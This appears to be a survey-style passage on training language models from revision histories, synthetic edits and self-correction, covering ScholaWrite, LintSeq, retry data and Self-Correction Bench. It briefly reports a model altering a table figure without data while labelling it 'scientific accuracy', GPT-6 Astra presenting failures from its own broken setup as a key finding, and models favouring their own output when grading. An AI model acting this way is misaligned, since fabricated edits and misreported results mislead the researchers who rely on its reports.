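| Linking sentences and paragraphs | 3.3% |
| Changing the visual format | 3.2% |
| Adjusting style and word choice | 1.6% |
| Fixing grammar | 1.4% |
| Correcting or updating scientific evidence | 0.7% |

Le and colleagues then tested whether models could learn from this record. One task was to predict what kind of action a writer would take next. On a scale from 0 to 1, BERT, a small language model from 2018, improved from 0.04 to 0.64 after fine-tuning on the logs, while Llama, a model with 8 billion parameters, improved only from 0.12 to 0.13. GPT-5 scored 0.41 without fine-tuning.

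In a second test, Llama revised the abstracts of four published papers for 100 rounds each, choosing an intention for each round. After fine-tuning on the logs, it used more kinds of action (9.75 on average, up from 6.75) and switched between writing and revising in a more human-like way. But its edits matched its chosen intention in only 16 rounds out of 100, compared with 38 for the original model. All three human evaluators approved of the original model's fluency, coherence and similarity to human writing, but none approved of the fine-tuned model's.

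The fine-tuned model had thus learned to imitate the pattern of revision better than it had learned to improve the text. This may be partly because the dataset is small and single keystrokes reveal little about why a sentence needed to change. The original model could also imitate revision without improving the text. In one session, it changed the acceptance rate in a table of results and labelled the edit "scientific accuracy", although it had no data from which to correct the figure.

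Larger collections of drafts are hard to obtain. Raw keystrokes show how people think as they write, including the ideas they abandon, and Le and colleagues believe this put off potential participants even though the researchers removed personal details. The logs also cover only work done in Overleaf, so they miss notes and outlines made elsewhere, and only one of the five papers has data from more than one of its authors.

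Earlier saved versions are easier to collect than keystrokes. *CASIMIR* (2024), a collection of 5.2 million edits to scientific articles, takes its versions from OpenReview, a site where researchers submit papers for review. These versions are usually less finished than the preprints researchers post publicly, and the changes from one version to the next are more substantial.

### How many edits correct a claim

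Only 0.7% of the actions in *ScholaWrite*, about 430, concern the accuracy of evidence. They make up roughly one in 36 of the revision actions, and edits for clarity are 16 times as common. The accuracy label covers updates as well as corrections, so some of the 430 may have replaced a result that was right at the time with a newer one. On the other hand, changing a correlation from 0.78 to 0.68 takes a keystroke or two, while rewording a paragraph takes many. Counting actions therefore makes factual corrections look rarer than counting complete edits would.

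Other datasets are less precise because their categories mix corrections with additions. In *CASIMIR*, 42% of edits change the content, 23% fix grammar or typing errors, 20% change the format and 15% improve the language. The content edits include every new paragraph and experiment, so fewer than 42% of edits correct a false claim, but the categories don't show how many fewer.

The 2026 survey by Lan and colleagues shows that this is a common problem. It traces how researchers have borrowed, merged and split categories of edits since 1981. They often start by separating edits that preserve the meaning from edits that change it. The survey's own simplified scheme puts correcting a factual error and adding a citation under "verification", so replacing a false sentence would get the same label as adding a source to a true one.

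The widely used IteraTeR dataset has an even broader category, "meaning-changed", which covers edits that update the text or add new information, according to the definitions listed in *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026). The original paper, *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022), gives an example from a research abstract. The writers had said that their method worked for any language, then added that they had so far applied it only to Brazilian Portuguese. This limits an overly broad claim, and a supervisor would want a model to learn that kind of revision. But the label doesn't distinguish this revision from the addition of an unrelated fact.

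News is an exception. *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024) uses categories designed with two journalists and a copy editor, and "correction" is a separate one. Newsrooms have good reason to make this distinction, because updating an article after events change is different from fixing one that was wrong when it was published.

### Style or substance

So far, models have learned much more about style than about substance from prose revisions, partly because corrections of substance are rare in the records and partly because developers have deliberately removed many of them. Kim and colleagues discarded edits that changed too much content, partly to make their model less likely to invent things. *RewriteLM* filtered out changes of meaning and then penalised them. Schick and colleagues kept such edits in PEER's training data but left them out when they tested the model on IteraTeR.

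This caution is justified. A grammatical error is visible in the sentence, so a model can learn a rule that works on other sentences. But nothing in "She died in 1945" shows that the year should be 1949, so a model that has to predict the correction without a source can only memorise that fact or learn to replace one plausible year with another. PEER avoids this by reading documents, and its results on updating articles suggest that the approach works to some extent. However, updating an article often means adding recent events to text that was never wrong, and none of the tests described here measures how well a model corrects false claims in particular.

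Researchers could build such a test from existing records. They could select edits that replaced a false statement, mix them with passages that needed no change, and search for documents using only the old text. A model would then have to decide whether the evidence contradicts the passage and, if so, how to rewrite it.

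## Recorded attempts compared with synthetic edits

Recorded revisions are hard to collect, and many of them correct nothing. A developer can avoid both problems by writing a program that generates earlier versions of a finished text. These synthetic edits take little effort to make, and the developer knows exactly what each one changes. But the program may not introduce the kinds of mistakes that people or models make, and one popular approach introduces none.

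### Splitting a finished program into edits

In *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024) describe LintSeq, an algorithm that turns a finished program into a series of edits. They wanted models to write code in steps. Commits didn't suit this well because they record when programmers save their work, which may not match how they write it. LintSeq uses a linter, a tool that checks code for errors without running it.

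Take a longer version of the page-count function:

```
def page_count(results, per_page):
    full = results // per_page
    extra = results % per_page > 0
    return full + extra
```

Here `extra` is true if some results are left over, and Python counts true as 1, so 41 results at ten to a page give 5 pages. LintSeq takes the function apart and then reverses the process:

1. It deletes a random line, say the one that defines `full`.
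2. It runs the linter, which reports that the last line now uses a name that doesn't exist. LintSeq deletes that line too and saves what remains as an earlier version.
3. It deletes another random line, say the one that defines `extra`. A function with no body is an error, so the opening line goes as well and nothing is left.
4. It puts the versions in reverse order and computes the diff between each one and the next.

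The model would then learn to write this function in two edits. One adds the opening line and `extra`, and the other adds `full` and the final line.

Piterbarg and colleagues made five such sequences for each of about 88,900 programs, and fine-tuned models either on the sequences or on the original programs. A 400-million-parameter model fine-tuned on the sequences solved 13.4% of the HumanEval problems in a single attempt, compared with 11.3% for one fine-tuned on the original programs. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the scores were 19.4% and 15.5%. These estimates are uncertain by about 2 points, so the HumanEval gain in particular may be due to chance. The benefit was clearer with ten attempts per problem, where using the sequences raised the MBPP score from 22.2% to 29.9%. This suggests that the model wrote a wider variety of programs.

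Performance also depends on which lines the algorithm deletes. When the researchers deleted lines at random, without using the linter, the same model's scores fell by more than a quarter on both benchmarks.

However, these sequences contain no corrections. Every line that LintSeq adds belongs to the finished program, so no edit replaces a wrong line. If the finished program has a bug, some edit introduces it and no later edit removes it. Piterbarg and colleagues acknowledge that a model fine-tuned only on this data can't handle edits that require deletion. They suggest mixing in human commits from CommitPackFT, or using reinforcement learning afterwards to teach the model when to delete.

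### What students' failed attempts add

*Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compares synthetic edits with real attempts. The data comes from Pencil Code, a free website where students learn to program, often by writing code that draws pictures. Each trace contains the successive versions of a program that a student ran, the time of each, the program's title (such as "snowman") and an anonymous student ID. The 3.8 million traces come from more than a million students and cover 2015 to 2024.

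Traces like these include failed attempts that a commit would leave out. Unlike the logs of academic writing in *ScholaWrite*, they do not record every keystroke, so each version is a program that the student thought worth trying.

Ross and colleagues continued pretraining copies of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on different forms of this data. One copy learned from the real traces, another from only the last program in each trace, and a third from synthetic traces that built up the last program by adding lines, much as LintSeq does. Those synthetic traces gave the model no practice at deletion, so the researchers also made a set in which an edit could add or delete any number of lines anywhere in the program.

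The test of error recovery used programs that had failed to run, written by students whose work was not in the training data. Each model received the student's attempts up to that point and wrote the rest of the trace. It also received a time for the next version, which could be varied to change how long the student appeared to have spent on it. The table shows how often the final program ran.

| Time before the next version | Real traces | Synthetic, additions only | Synthetic, additions and deletions |
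|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 64% | 39% | 41% |
| 1 second | 60% | 39% | 40% |
| 60 seconds | 64% | 45% | 40% |

The model trained only on additions was at an obvious disadvantage, because adding lines to the end of a program can't fix some errors. In one example, a student had used the colour "babyblue", which Pencil Code doesn't recognise. The more complex synthetic traces are therefore a more informative comparison. They contained plenty of deletions, yet the model trained on them did about as badly. Ross and colleagues think this is because random edits treat all lines alike, whereas students are more likely to make mistakes in some parts of a program than in others, for example when they define a function.

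This is the best direct evidence that models learn something about repair from real attempts that they do not learn from synthetic edits. But every test began with a real student's attempts, which resemble the real traces but neither kind of synthetic trace. Some of the roughly 20-point gap may come from this similarity. A synthetic method that places mistakes where students tend to make them might also narrow the gap.

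The test has other limits. A program that runs isn't necessarily correct, and a model could make one run by deleting the line that fails, even if that line was meant to draw the snowman's head. The programs are beginners' exercises, and the model is tiny by current standards. The researchers also trained a model with 1 billion parameters, but they compared only how closely its finished programs resembled the students'. Training on traces scored 0.284 for resemblance, and training on the same amount of data from final programs scored 0.262. The errors in the test were the students' own, so the results don't show whether the model would recover from its own errors.

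A model that imitates students' revisions also learns to make the ones that worsen a program. Ross and colleagues measured how often an edit took a program further from its final version, and found that the model partly reproduced this tendency. The model also learned a representation of each student. When the researchers replaced a student's representation with that of a strong student, who had written many programs and rarely moved away from the goal, more of the final programs ran, but they were less like what the original student went on to write. Being able to choose which student the model imitates is useful for a tutor that needs to follow a student's thinking. A developer who only wants a model to correct code would have to train it on the better revisers or tell it which ones to imitate.

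### Adding mistakes on purpose

Ye and colleagues generated synthetic school maths problems and inserted mistakes into the solutions. Each step of a solution calculates one quantity, and some quantities depend on others. For example, a solution might need the number of classrooms before it can work out the number of chairs. An inserted mistake would start to calculate the chairs too early. A special marker meaning "go back" would follow immediately, and the solution would then continue with the classrooms.

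Before each correct step, the program inserts a mistake with probability r. After inserting one, it inserts another with the same probability, and so on. The average number of mistakes before a step is therefore

r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

A rate of 0.5 means one mistake for every correct step. The researchers pretrained small models from scratch at several rates, each on the same number of tokens, so models trained on more mistakes were trained on fewer problems. The hardest problems in the table need 23 operations, while the training problems for that test needed at most 15.

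| Rate of inserted mistakes | Hardest problems, no mask | Hardest problems, mistakes masked | Average of all tests, no mask | Average of all tests, mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | – | 91.8% | – |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 78.5% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 87.5% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 87.8% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 94.8% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Accuracy rose with the rate of mistakes, and masking them made almost no difference on average. A model can learn from so many wrong steps without copying them because the mistakes are spread over many possibilities. Suppose two possible next steps are correct and eight are wrong, and half of the training examples continue with a mistake. Each correct step then has a probability of about 0.25 and each wrong one about 0.06, so a model that favours likely steps will still choose a correct one. At a mistake rate of 0.2,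 the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. At 0.5 it went back two to four times, and masking reduced that number.

This explanation assumes that the mistakes are varied, but real mistakes often aren't. If most programmers who write the page-count function make the same rounding error, that error could become the most likely line in the data. The model might then learn to write the error, even if it also learned to correct it. The maths results therefore don't show that masking is unnecessary for real histories.

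Ye and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit without retry data, their name for mistakes followed by corrections. They had a model trained on error-free solutions rewrite any step that a 99%-accurate error detector rejected. This raised accuracy on the hardest problems only from 78% to about 80%. A perfect detector, which they consider unrealistic, gave a significantly larger gain, so the real detector's few errors limited the method.

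### Why later fine-tuning fell short

Ye and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on retry data with a mistake rate of 0.2 could add the skill to an existing model, which would be cheaper than pretraining a new one. They used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of new ones. Depending on the settings, the fine-tuned models' average accuracy was between 85.2% and 92.9%, compared with 91.8% for the original model and 96.2% for a model pretrained on such data. Masking did matter in fine-tuning, especially when there were few new parameters.

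They suggest that a model has to change its internal calculations to find an alternative after a mistake, and that LoRA can't make large enough changes. Fine-tuning all the parameters worked, raising the average to 96.9%, but it took as many tokens of retry data as pretraining had, so it amounted to a second round of pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that a small adjustment isn't enough, but leaves open whether a developer could add the skill in a long midtraining stage.

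In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a more practical task, turning questions into database queries. They had GPT-4o write the reasoning steps for 9,135 queries, inserted mistakes into those steps, and continued pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter code model on them. After training on error-free steps, the model wrote queries that returned the right results 54.7% of the time. Inserting mistakes at a rate of 0.2 raised this to 58.7%. All five rates they tried improved overall accuracy, but three of them made the model worse on the most difficult questions.

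LoRA again did badly, with a best score of 50.1%. However, Raczkowska and colleagues compared it with full training on error-free data, not with LoRA on error-free data, so LoRA may have been too weak to teach the task whether or not the data contained mistakes.

They also found that the model was less confident in the words before the "go back" marker than in the words after it, and took this as a sign that it had learned to correct itself. But the training mistakes were random, so the model could never have predicted them with much confidence. The same difference would probably appear in a model that had only learned to imitate random mistakes followed by corrections.

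The most serious counter-evidence comes from *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), in which Wu, Kapur and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the worked solutions contained one to four inserted mistakes, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They masked the mistakes and designed them to resemble the models' own. In multiplication, their program could produce exactly the same wrong step for over 95% of the real errors they sampled.

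The fine-tuned models detected most of the inserted mistakes, but usually missed errors from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. Qwen's detection rate on Sudoku fell from 94% for inserted mistakes to 8% for the copy's errors, and Gemma's on multiplication fell from 83% to 20%. On multiplication, Qwen detected 78% of the copy's errors but corrected only 40%, and it sometimes repeated the same wrong step after flagging a mistake. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points in multiplication, and by about 10 points in Sudoku for two of the three models.

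These results don't contradict those of Ye and colleagues, who pretrained their models on retry data from the start and measured whether the final answers were right. But they show that including similar errors in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise its natural errors. Natural errors occur where the model already assigns a high probability to the wrong step, so they are harder to detect than random mistakes, which often fall where the model would have got the step right.

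### Mistakes that need no understanding

Inserting real mistakes requires knowing which steps are wrong, which is easy in generated problems and difficult in ordinary text, so Ye and colleagues tried a cruder method. They took a step from later in the correct solution, inserted it too early, and followed it with the "go back" marker. This requires no understanding of the problem, so a program can do it, but some of the "mistakes" are harmless because the order of the steps doesn't always matter.

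At a rate of 0.1, the crude method gave an average accuracy of 95.5%, slightly higher than the 94.9% for true mistakes. At 0.5, its accuracy fell to 74.6%, while true mistakes gave their best results. This is probably because the crude method often labels a correct step as a mistake, so a model that sees enough of these labels learns to treat correct steps as mistakes. Raczkowska and colleagues got their best results from the same method. Real histories also contain false corrections, such as reverted improvements and changes of taste, and these experiments suggest that a model can tolerate some of them but not too many.

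### Learning to delete

The "go back" marker leaves the mistake in the output, but the model in *Reviser* can delete text. It writes by choosing one action at a time: insert a token, move the cursor, delete the token to the left of the cursor, or stop. Another program carries out each action on the text.

The training sequences are synthetic. A program generates an order in which somebody could have written a finished text. The wrong tokens that the model learns to delete come from within four positions of the right token in the same text. To test what the models had learned, the experiments inserted a token as though the model had just typed it and measured the probability that the model would delete it next.

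| Planted token | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|
| A repeat of the token before it | 0.85–0.87 |
| Another token from nearby in the text | 0.51–0.53 |
| A random token | 0.14–0.19 |
| A plausible wrong token chosen by GPT-2 | 0.05 |
| The correct token | 0.04 |

The models learned to delete obvious slips of the kind they had practised on, but deleted a plausible wrong token hardly more often than a correct one. Models trained without any wrong tokens never deleted. When the models wrote freely, all but 15 of 68,526 deletions removed the token they had just typed, so they almost never went back to reconsider an earlier phrase.

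What the models deleted depended on the source of the wrong tokens. With random words from the general vocabulary, the probability of deleting a random token rose to 0.43, but the probability of deleting a repeat fell from 0.82 to 0.15. With plausible words from GPT-2, the model learned little about deleting any kind of error, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to teach correction with realistic synthetic mistakes. The models have only 100 or 300 million parameters, though, and a larger one might be able to tell a plausible wrong word from the right one.

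*Reviser* also compared synthetic writing orders with orders based on statistics from recorded human writing sessions. People mostly wrote from left to right and seldom moved the cursor. Models trained on the human orders wrote better text than those trained on the main synthetic order, but about as well as a model that always wrote from left to right. This comparison covers only writing order, because the training sequences did not include people's mistakes and repairs.

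A version called Reviser-Edit learned to revise existing drafts from edit sequences computed from the differences between old and new texts. It used a third as many steps as a similar model that rewrote the whole text, but it was worse at leaving good text alone. Given sentences that human editors had already revised, the smaller version of Reviser-Edit returned 5% unchanged, compared with 30% for the rewriting model.

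### Edits inferred from a bad answer and a good one

*Second Thoughts are Best* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses inferred edits to change what an answer recommends. Its data pairs an unacceptable answer to a moral situation with an acceptable one. For instance, someone who finds a wallet might say "I kept the wallet" or "I returned the wallet to its owner". An algorithm finds a minimal sequence of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the unacceptable answer into the acceptable one.

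Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of turning the first i words of the unacceptable answer into the first j words of the acceptable one. The algorithm fills in a table with the smallest of three options:

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + cost of a deletion, D(i, j−1) + cost of an insertion, D(i−1, j−1) + cost of a replacement }

Replacing a word with the same word counts as 0. If every other operation counts as 1, the wallet example takes one replacement ("kept" becomes "returned") and three insertions. Liu and colleagues varied how much each operation counted to get different edit sequences for the same pair. They then fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to read the situation and the unacceptable answer, then write the edits followed by the acceptable answer.

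People rated how much the model had improved each answer on a scale from 1 to 7. After fine-tuning on the edits, the model averaged 3.80, 4.87 and 3.86 on three datasets. Many answers were acceptable but too general, so the researchers added reinforcement learning to reward answers that fitted the situation. This raised the averages to 4.85, 5.48 and 5.57. A 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, given only a prompt, averaged 4.20, 3.92 and 3.06.

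Learning the edits themselves seems to have helped, since models that learned to go straight from the unacceptable answer to the acceptable one did substantially worse on new kinds of values, especially early in training. A person could also change one of the written edits, and the model would complete the rest to match.

This synthetic-edit method teaches a model to delete content as well as typing slips. But every training example starts with an answer that needs to change, so the model gets no practice at deciding whether something is wrong. The edits are also just the smallest set of changes that turns one answer into another, so they don't show how anyone came to reject the first answer. An edit such as "replace 'kept' with 'returned'" gives no reason for the change.

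### Realistic mistakes and useful ones

In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience tried to tell synthetic bugs from real ones taken from GitHub issues. They were right 55% of the time, only a little better than guessing. This shows that the synthetic bugs looked plausible to people, but not that a model would learn as much from them as from real ones.

How a bug arises may matter more. *BugPilot* (2025) compares bugs that coding agents introduced by accident during development work with bugs inserted deliberately. A model fine-tuned on repairs of the accidental bugs did 2% better than one fine-tuned on twice as many repairs of deliberate ones. The accidental bugs are still synthetic because no human programmer made them, but each is a real failure to do what the agent was trying to do. Pencil Code's traces also contain real failures of this kind, unlike random edits to a finished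 program.

If accidental errors are the most useful, a model could also supply its own. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues for training a model to repair the errors it currently makes instead of random substitutions.

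## Why models that fix other people's errors miss their own

A model that can fix a mistake may still leave it uncorrected when it appears in the model's own answer. Tsui built *Self-Correction Bench* to measure this gap. The results matter for revision histories because a commit gives the model faulty code as input, much as a user would.

### One error in two places

In one version of Tsui's example, a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds, "The answer is 3." The model replies that this is wrong and gives 2. In the other version, the user asks only the question, and Tsui writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply before letting the model continue. The model then ends its reply without correcting the error. The words are the same in both versions, and only the marker showing whose turn it is has moved.

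A model that leaves an error in place may not know the right answer, or it may know it and not use it. The comparison helps to separate these explanations, because a model that corrects the user's copy of an error evidently knows enough to correct its own copy. The self-correction blind spot is

blind spot = 1 − A(own) / A(user)

A(own) is the share of questions on which the model still reaches the right final answer when the error is in its own reply, and A(user) is the share when the error is in the user's message. On school maths problems with planted errors, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time in the user condition but only 1.9% of the time in the other:

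1 − 0.019 / 0.652 = 0.971

Llama's blind spot on these problems is therefore about 97%. A model that did equally well in both conditions would score 0.

Tsui tested 14 open models, none of them reasoning models (models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer). The three test sets were 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A; 1,313 school maths solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted a mistake; and 448 harder maths problems with real mistakes from a language model's solutions. The average blind spot was 64.5%.

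Models varied widely around that average. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%. The blind spot also appears outside maths, averaging 62.8% across four models on logic puzzles and on keeping track of shuffled objects. Two closed models had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both are now old, and outsiders can't run this test on most closed models because they can't write the start of the models' replies.

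### Errors the models really made

Planted errors make the comparison fair, but they don't show how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui therefore also took wrong answers that three small models had actually given and showed each model its own answers in the user's message. The formula isn't informative for this sample, because it includes only answers the model got wrong and left uncorrected, which makes A(own) zero by construction. When the errors seemed to come from a user, the models fixed between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the collection.

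Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. The remaining errors are ambiguous, because the model may not have known the right answer whether the error was its own or someone else's. Even the lower bound may be slightly too high, because a model also gets credit if it solves the problem from scratch without noticing the error. The samples are also small, and the estimate for one model's factual errors is 5.3%, plus or minus 5.1 points.

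These numbers are much lower than those for planted errors. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of the planted school maths errors in a user's message, but from only 9.9% of its own mistakes in one collection of maths problems. That collection includes olympiad problems, but leaving out its two hardest parts raises the figure only to 12.4%. Small models, then, fail to correct most natural errors even when somebody else appears to have made them.

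One remedy Tsui suggests is to pass a model's output to another agent as input, so that an internal error becomes an external one. These results suggest that a copy of the same small model would catch perhaps only one error in ten, though a different or stronger model might catch many more.

### Corrections missing from the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used to fine-tune a general model into an assistant. People who write these examples submit finished answers, and people who rate answers prefer polished ones, so the fine-tuning data lacks corrections for much the same reason published text does.

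To check this, Tsui counted correction markers such as "Wait", "However", "Hold on" and "Hmm". In five ordinary fine-tuning sets, the median example contained none, and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. One of the five ordinary sets is OpenAssistant, the source of the dialogues in OctoCoder's training.

The counts are a crude measure because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so they contain more of any common word, and because "however" often introduces a contrast rather than a correction. The counts also can't establish that the missing corrections cause the blind spot. To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short traces from the set with a median count of 30.

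| Test set | Right, error in user's message | Right, error in own reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, before | 79.7% | 13.6% | 82.9% |
| Trivial questions, after | 67.8% | 61.9% | 8.8% |
| School maths, before | 65.2% | 1.9% | 97.1% |
| School maths, after | 55.6% | 36.3% | 34.7% |
| Harder maths, before | 18.1% | 2.0% | 88.9% |
| Harder maths, after | 29.5% | 23.2% | 21.2% |

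The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average, partly because the model became worse at correcting users' errors on the first two sets, and a lower A(user) makes the blind spot smaller. If A(user) had stayed at 65.2% on school maths, the blind spot after fine-tuning would have been 44% instead of 35%. But the model also recovered from far more errors in its own replies, and that improvement doesn't depend on A(user). Over 98% of the traces were about subjects other than maths, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting.

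It is harder to say which part of the traces produced the habit. As a control, Tsui fine-tuned the model on the same data with the reasoning removed, and concluded that the error-correction content accounts for a large share of the improvement. But this control removes ordinary working along with the corrections. The solutions that remain also still rule out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which, as Tsui notes, works much like trying something and correcting it. Deleting only the corrections would be a better test.

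The fine-tuning used LoRA, a lightweight method that largely failed when Ye and colleagues used it to teach small models to go back after a mistake. The difference may be that Llama could already correct a user's errors. Fine-tuning only had to get it to apply this ability to its own replies, whereas the models in the earlier experiment had to learn the ability itself.

Much heavier fine-tuning had a similar effect. DeepSeek trained two Llama models on 600,000 reasoning traces, and their blind spots were 84.1% smaller on average than the original models'. The larger one did slightly better on both maths sets when the error was in its own reply. The smaller one still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

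### What one added word can do

Tsui also tried adding one word after the error in the model's reply, without further training. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Own reply, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
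| Own reply, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Own reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. This is strong evidence that the models could already make most of these corrections, since one word could hardly have taught them the arithmetic.

The benchmark result overstates how useful "Wait" is as a remedy, because every reply in the benchmark contains an error and should be reconsidered. In ordinary use, most replies may be right, and a model told to reconsider them may spoil some, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when Stav and colleagues had it review its answers.

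The result also raises a doubt about what the benchmark measures, because part of the blind spot may come from a learned sense of when an answer is finished and have little to do with whose answer it is. The model has to write a reply when the error is in the user's message, but it can just stop when the error ends its own reply, as it did after "The answer is 3." Adding "Wait" makes stopping there very unlikely. Extra space doesn't help a model that is unlikely to continue. With four times the space, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the harder maths rose from 77.5% to 93.8% when the error was in the user's message, but only from 47.5% to 50.9% when it was in its own reply.

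### A direction inside the model

Tsui looked for the difference between the two conditions inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model processes a token, it passes a long list of numbers from one layer to the next. Call this list h. Tsui recorded h at the last token of each error in both conditions and averaged the difference over many errors:

d = average of (h when the error is in the model's reply − h when it is in the user's message)

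Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. If it really affects correction, then subtracting it while the model processes an error in its own reply should make a correction more likely. At one layer, Tsui replaced h with

h − αd

where α sets the strength of the change. On school maths, this raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8% at a strength of 3, and to 31.4% at a strength of 5. Changes of the same size in a random direction never took it above 2.8%. Qwen rose from 19.0% to 60.8% at a strength of 5, though a random change had almost no effect. Tsui computed d from the school maths problems alone, and it also worked on the other two sets, except on Qwen's trivial questions, where the blind spot was small to begin with.

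So the models represent the two conditions differently, and the difference partly controls whether they correct an error. Moving an error from the reply to the user's message changes both its role and its place in the conversation, so this doesn't show that the models recognise their own work, and Tsui makes no claim about authorship. At the highest strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before making the correction, as though its own text had become a user's message. This fits the idea that the start of a new turn plays an important part in prompting a correction.

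"Wait" seems to work differently. It barely moves h along d, by the equivalent of a strength of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, yet it greatly improves correction in both models. Tsui suspects that models learned in pretraining that people reconsider after words like this one. On this account, a model needs the knowledge to fix an error and either the right conversational role or a trigger to make it reconsider.

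### A proposed mathematical explanation

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offered a different explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal numbers and ask whether it grows or fades as the model continues writing. Let Jₜ be the matrix that describes how a small change at one step alters the next. Over T steps, the combined effect is the product of these matrices:

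F = J₁ J₂ … J_T

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Applying F repeatedly makes a disturbance fade if ρ is below 1 and can make it grow if ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They report a ρ of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models with blind spots above 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%.

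The proof doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. It treats a user's error as words in the prompt and a model's own error as a disturbance that arises inside the model, but in *Self-Correction Bench* the experimenter inserted both errors as text.

Their explanation of "Wait" has a similar problem. They calculate that a marker triggers a correction if its relative effect on the internal numbers exceeds

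(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Petrova and Vejsiu estimate the effect of "Wait" at 0.243, well above the threshold of 0.026 that they get by setting ρ to 0.95. But by their theorem, a model with a ρ of 0.95 has no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. A model with a blind spot has a ρ of 1 or more, which makes the threshold zero or negative, so any marker would pass. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous in this range, so they have no explanation for why "Wait" works better than "But".

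They also give the blind spot without any remedy as 64.5%, Tsui's average for 14 models, but the four text models they list average about 36%. The link between ρ and the blind spot may still be worth investigating, since Tsui's account doesn't rule out errors that grow. For now, the missing corrections and the role direction are better supported, because Tsui changed each and observed the effect.

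### Reasoning models and current agents

Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. The Qwen3 models are the most informative cases because they can answer with or without reasoning first. Across the three test sets, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own replies without reasoning and 89.4% with it. Adding "Wait" without reasoning raised recovery from 4.5% to 79.3%. Since the model is the same in all three cases, it must be able to correct these errors throughout, and whether it does depends largely on the format of the conversation.

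Leading models can apparently still miss their own errors, even though they now reason before they answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one case. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work and graded them as it would grade an employee. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although the empty answers should have been a strong hint that something was wrong with the setup.

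The following month, Epoch AI tested six models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

These findings show that current models still miss faults in their own work, but they don't establish a blind spot in Tsui's sense. That would require a matched comparison, such as giving GPT-6 Astra the same flawed experiment presented as a colleague's work, because it might have missed the token limit there too.

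Models also tend to prefer their own output, which is a separate problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse. A model that compares finished answers usually receives them all as input, including its own, so moving a model's work into the input may help it notice a plain error without making it a fair judge of the work as a whole.

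### What this implies for commits

A model trained on the page-count commit receives the faulty function as input, so it never has to interrupt its own answer. This resembles the user condition, in which the 14 models already recovered from 88% of the planted school maths errors. More training of this kind would probably make models better at correcting errors in their input, which they can already do, but do little to help them correct errors in their own answers.

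Training on commits could widen the gap between how often a model corrects other people's errors and how often it corrects its own. Suppose a model recovers from 60% of errors in a user's message and 30% of errors in its own replies. Its blind spot, the relative shortfall between the two rates, is 50%. If training on commits raises the first rate to 75% and leaves the second at 30%, the blind spot grows to 60%, even though the model corrects its own errors as often as before.

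This is an inference, because Tsui did not test commits or any other human edits, and the traces that reduced the blind spot came from a reasoning model. The comparison also fits some data layouts less well than others. In the single-file histories that Singhal and colleagues use, nothing marks the old code as a user's, and the model learns to produce one change after another. Wei and colleagues formatted full pull requests as conversations in which the faulty first commit is in the assistant's turn, but the assistant repairs it after a reviewer's comment in the user's turn.

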